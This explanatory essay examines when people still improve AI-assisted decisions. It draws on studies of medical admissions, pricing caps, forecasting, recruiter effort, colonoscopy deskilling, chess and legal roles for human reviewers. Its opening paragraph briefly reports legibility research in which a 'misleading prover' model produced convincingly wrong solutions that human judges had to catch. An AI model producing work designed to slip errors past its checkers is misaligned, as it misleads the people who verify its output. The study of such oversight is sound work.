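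The critics' evidence counts against rewarding work for seeming clear, which is different from rewarding work that helps people find mistakes. In the prover–verifier game, a solution is legible only if the checker accepts it when it is right and rejects similar-looking wrong ones. Ratings such as those of Emmons and colleagues don't test this, because their definition allows even confused reasoning to be fully legible. To find out whether clearer explanations are worth the trade-off, a developer could plant errors in some of them and count how many of the errors people find. Kirchner and colleagues did something similar by showing people the misleading prover's solutions, and people caught fewer of the errors in later rounds. But this was a pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

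## When is a person still worth including?

Legible work helps a person find a machine's mistakes only if the person can recognise them. To improve a decision, the person has to know something that the machine does not use, or pursue an aim that its objective leaves out. Someone less accurate than the machine can still do this, so comparing accuracies does not show whether a person can improve the decision.

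### Do experts know things that are not in the data?

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, but a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, could have been used instead. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

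| Who decides | Correct decisions | Patients who belonged in hospital and got in |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% |
| Risk score, admitting above 1 | 60% | 98% |
| Risk score, admitting above 7 | 79% | 73% |

The score can be far more accurate than the doctors, though with the higher threshold it would send home over a quarter of the patients who belonged in hospital. To find out whether the doctors nevertheless knew something extra, Alur and colleagues compared patients whom the score could not tell apart:

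1. They paired patients who matched on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, they tossed a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then counted the errors across all pairs. They repeated this 1,000 times.
3. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, a swap would be as likely to remove errors as to add them. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the doctors probably knew more.

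Among 1,000 matched pairs, swapping which patient was admitted changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the right patient, which is very unlikely to be chance. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts could fully reproduce what the doctors knew. For instance, the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, but a doctor can ask.

One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome, since a patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there. Other specialists decided on that treatment, and the researchers could see who came back, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The doctors' advantage might also disappear if the hospital recorded more facts.

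Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the idea into a method that uses expert judgement to separate cases an algorithm cannot distinguish. They find that even where algorithms are better on average, people can improve predictions for particular cases that can be identified in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that the meaning of this result depends on which algorithms the designer considers. If these are all simple, the expert may just be making better use of the same data, and a stronger model could do the same.

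### Asking for the person's decision first

An algorithm can use a doctor's extra information even if no one knows what that information is. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) proposes asking what the doctor intends to do and treating the answer as one more fact about the patient.

Suppose a group of patients have identical records, and doctors would send half of them to intensive care. The table shows how many would survive.

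| | If admitted to intensive care | If not admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would admit | 74% | 64% |
| Doctor would not admit | 88% | 92% |
| All patients | 81% | 78% |

The 74% and the 92% can be observed in ordinary practice, because these patients get what their doctor intends. The bottom row comes from a randomised trial. The remaining figures follow from the averages, since 2 × 81 − 74 = 88 and 2 × 78 − 92 = 64. An algorithm that uses only the records should admit everyone, and 81% survive. An algorithm that also knows the doctor's intention should follow it, and 83% survive. For other groups of patients, the best rule may be to ignore the doctor's intention or even do the opposite.

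Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses doctors' intentions does at least as well, on average, as both the doctors' existing practice and the best rule that ignores those intentions. Knowing the intentions adds nothing if the records already contain everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. A hospital therefore can't consistently say both that its records are complete in this sense and that its doctors' intuition improves on them.

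The evidence from real patients is too imprecise to show how much this helps. In data on 13,011 patients from 48 British hospitals, estimated seven-day survival was 86% under actual practice, 93% under the best rule without intentions (95% confidence interval 40% to 100%) and 97% under the best rule with them (77% to 100%).

The guarantee also holds only if doctors form their intentions as they did when the researchers collected the data. They may answer differently if they know that an algorithm will use their answer, and may change how they decide if they learn that it often reverses their decisions.

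### Do human limits lose their value as data grow?

People can also use their knowledge to set limits, as when a petrol station manager caps the price that software may charge. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) shows that such limits usually stop helping if the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the limit doesn't improve.

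In the simplest example, the algorithm averages n noisy observations of the best price, each with variance σ². Its expected squared error is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A fixed cap that is too low by d is certain to help if d² is at most σ²/(2n), and certain not to help if d² is at least σ²/n. With a standard deviation of $1 and a cap that is 10 cents too low, the cap helps for up to 50 observations and does harm from 100 onwards. A cap that is never below the best price can't do harm, but if it is very high, it rarely changes the estimate.

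Human limits can still be useful when an algorithm has a lot of data but is learning the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues describe three such cases: the algorithm lacks important knowledge, uses the wrong type of model, or learns from contaminated data.

Competition gives the clearest example of software lacking knowledge that a manager has. Suppose a shop sells 12 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If the two prices have always moved together and the software has no data on the rival, it will estimate sales as 12 − p and recommend a price of 6. When the rival charges 4, this brings in 24, while a manager who matches the rival's price earns 32. More data in which the two prices move together would never correct the software's estimate.

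### Why two good estimates are not enough

Suppose a person and a machine both have useful information and are both well calibrated. It may seem safe to average their estimates or follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that neither is safe under these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and the score is the share of correct ones.
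- Each party states a calibrated probability.
- A fixed rule turns the stated probabilities into an answer, using no other information and no element of chance.
- The rule has to work for every possible set of cases, however the two parties' estimates are related.

Any rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must then essentially always follow the same party. The only important exception is that the rule may follow the other party when that party is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because an estimate that is calibrated overall may be badly wrong in the cases where the two parties disagree.

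The following example applies the construction in the proof to 34 patients. The doctor gives the higher estimate in half of each row, and the machine in the other half.

| The two estimates of the risk | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% and 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 20% and 0% | 24 | 0 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. Each estimates a 60% chance of illness for five patients, of whom three are ill, and a 20% chance for 15, of whom three are ill. Either one working alone makes five errors. Averaging their estimates makes six, and so does following whichever is more confident, because both rules declare all six ill patients healthy. Following the doctor except when the machine is certain makes three errors. But a hospital with records of both estimates and the outcomes would notice that every patient in the first row is ill, and could avoid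 all errors.

The theorem therefore supports collecting data on how the two parties' errors are related, which learning to defer already requires. It shows that each simple rule fails for some possible set of cases, not that such rules fail often. Combining answers can work well if the errors are independent. The theorem doesn't cover other scores, such as squared error, under which the average of two estimates is never worse than the less accurate estimate.

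Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what people can do when they don't know how good the AI is. A scientist can easily compare a language model's forecasts with their own, but needs expensive experiments to find out which were right. In the researchers' basic model, errors follow a bell curve, and using the AI is guaranteed to reduce the person's expected squared error only if

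γ < δ · v

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth (a measure of how much the two move together), γ is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's, and v is the share of the variance in the person's estimate that is noise. For example, if v is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough. The comparison is with the person alone, so the condition does not guarantee that the team beats the AI.

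In practice, people and models often err in the same direction. On a set of forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters had a correlation of 0.96. Recalibrating the human forecasts cut their squared error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts didn't reduce it further. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and adding GPT-5 reduced the error by about 3%. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that asked the model to think differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. Newer models may behave differently, though greater accuracy alone would not make their errors less like people's.

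### How a better machine can weaken its partner

People also have to make an effort to use what they know, and a good machine gives them less reason to. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An employer chooses how reliable to make an AI and whether the AI or a person has the final say. The person must make an effort to find out which option is best. An employer who needs that effort can do better by giving the person the final say and investing less in the AI's reliability.

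A simplified version shows why. Suppose a person who makes effort e finds the right answer with probability e, and otherwise accepts the machine's answer, which is right with probability p. The team's accuracy is e + (1 − e)p. If a right answer is worth 1 to the person and the effort subtracts e²/4 from that value, the person's best choice is e = 2(1 − p).

| Machine's accuracy | Person's effort | Team's accuracy | Team's accuracy minus burden of effort |
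|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 92% | 0.76 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 92% | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.95 |

Improving the machine from 60% to 75% makes the team less accurate, because the person puts in less effort. Beyond 75%, the machine's improvement outweighs the lost effort. The last column rises throughout, so only an employer who ignores the burden on staff would prefer the less reliable machine. An employer who could observe effort and pay for it would also have less reason to weaken the machine.

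*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Recruiters given a better AI were less accurate in assessing applicants than those given a worse one. They also spent less time on each CV and accepted the AI's choice more often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. This is strong evidence that reduced effort can lower accuracy, but an employer can't use it to work out how weak a machine should be for a different job.

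Long use of an algorithm may also reduce what people can contribute. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so loss of skill may not explain the whole drop.

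People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test of understanding, compared with 67% for those who could not. A hospital or software company that relies on people to catch the machine's errors may therefore get worse results over time.

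### Chess since 2005

A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament let players use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, against opponents including grandmasters with their own computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to examine particular positions deeply. Like the students who steered delivery routes, they contributed by guiding the search.

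Crootof, Kaminski and Price write in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that human-machine chess teams outperformed people and machines alone "for at least some time". Engines are now rated hundreds of points above the best human players. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would score less than 2% of the available points on average.

There is little evidence on whether people still add anything to chess engines. In correspondence chess, players can consult engines for days before each move, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. The draws could mean that people add nothing, or that both players improve on their engines and still draw. A better test would match an assisted player against the same engine alone, with equal time and computing power.

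In chess, one would expect the human contribution to disappear early, because the board shows all the relevant facts and the rules define winning exactly, so people can contribute only better analysis. By contrast, a doctor who learns something by talking to a patient can still add it to the analysis of a far more capable machine, unless the machine can also question the patient.

### Some tasks need people more than others

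The need for people varies from task to task, even within one laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 79% of tasks unaided when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

Where a person is worth including depends on these rates and on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a person takes one hour to do a task and can check an agent's attempt perfectly in 18 minutes. Checking 100 monitoring tasks and redoing the 21 failures takes 51 hours, compared with 100 hours to do them all by hand. For the code, checking and redoing the 75 failures takes 105 hours, so the person would be faster without the agent. If checking took six minutes, the totals would be 31 and 85 hours, and the agent would save time on both.

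### Reasons other than accuracy

An institution may want a person involved even when the machine decides better alone. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for that person. Some concern performance, such as correcting errors or taking over in an emergency. Others include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and preserving jobs.

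These aims need different measures of success. If a regulator requires human approval to slow down automated trading, the delay shouldn't be counted as lost performance, because it is the purpose of the rule. Other decisions require a person's consent. Crootof and colleagues mention a medical program that assumes blood transfusions are available, although a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness may refuse one. Predicting survival more accurately would not justify letting the program make that choice for the patient.

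The law often requires a person to be involved before anyone has measured accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than 40 American government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They warn against adding a person merely to offset a machine's faults, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A team can combine the weaknesses of both as well as the strengths such lists lead people to expect, and it can add new errors when one hands over to the other.

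Few drivers can take over a car well with a second's notice. This is a problem if a carmaker has the car return control when it meets unexpected debris, reasoning that people handle debris better than software does. American regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before a crash. A driver in this position can't prevent the accident but may still get the blame.

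A person can also make a bad system better without making it acceptable. Michigan's software for detecting benefit fraud accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among the accusations a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. But reviewers who are wrong that often also need better evidence and more reliable software.

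Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers say what the person is there to do and then regulate the whole system, including its alerts, training and handovers. A person meant to correct errors needs relevant information and enough time to use it, while one who hears appeals needs the authority to change the decision, even if the machine is usually right.
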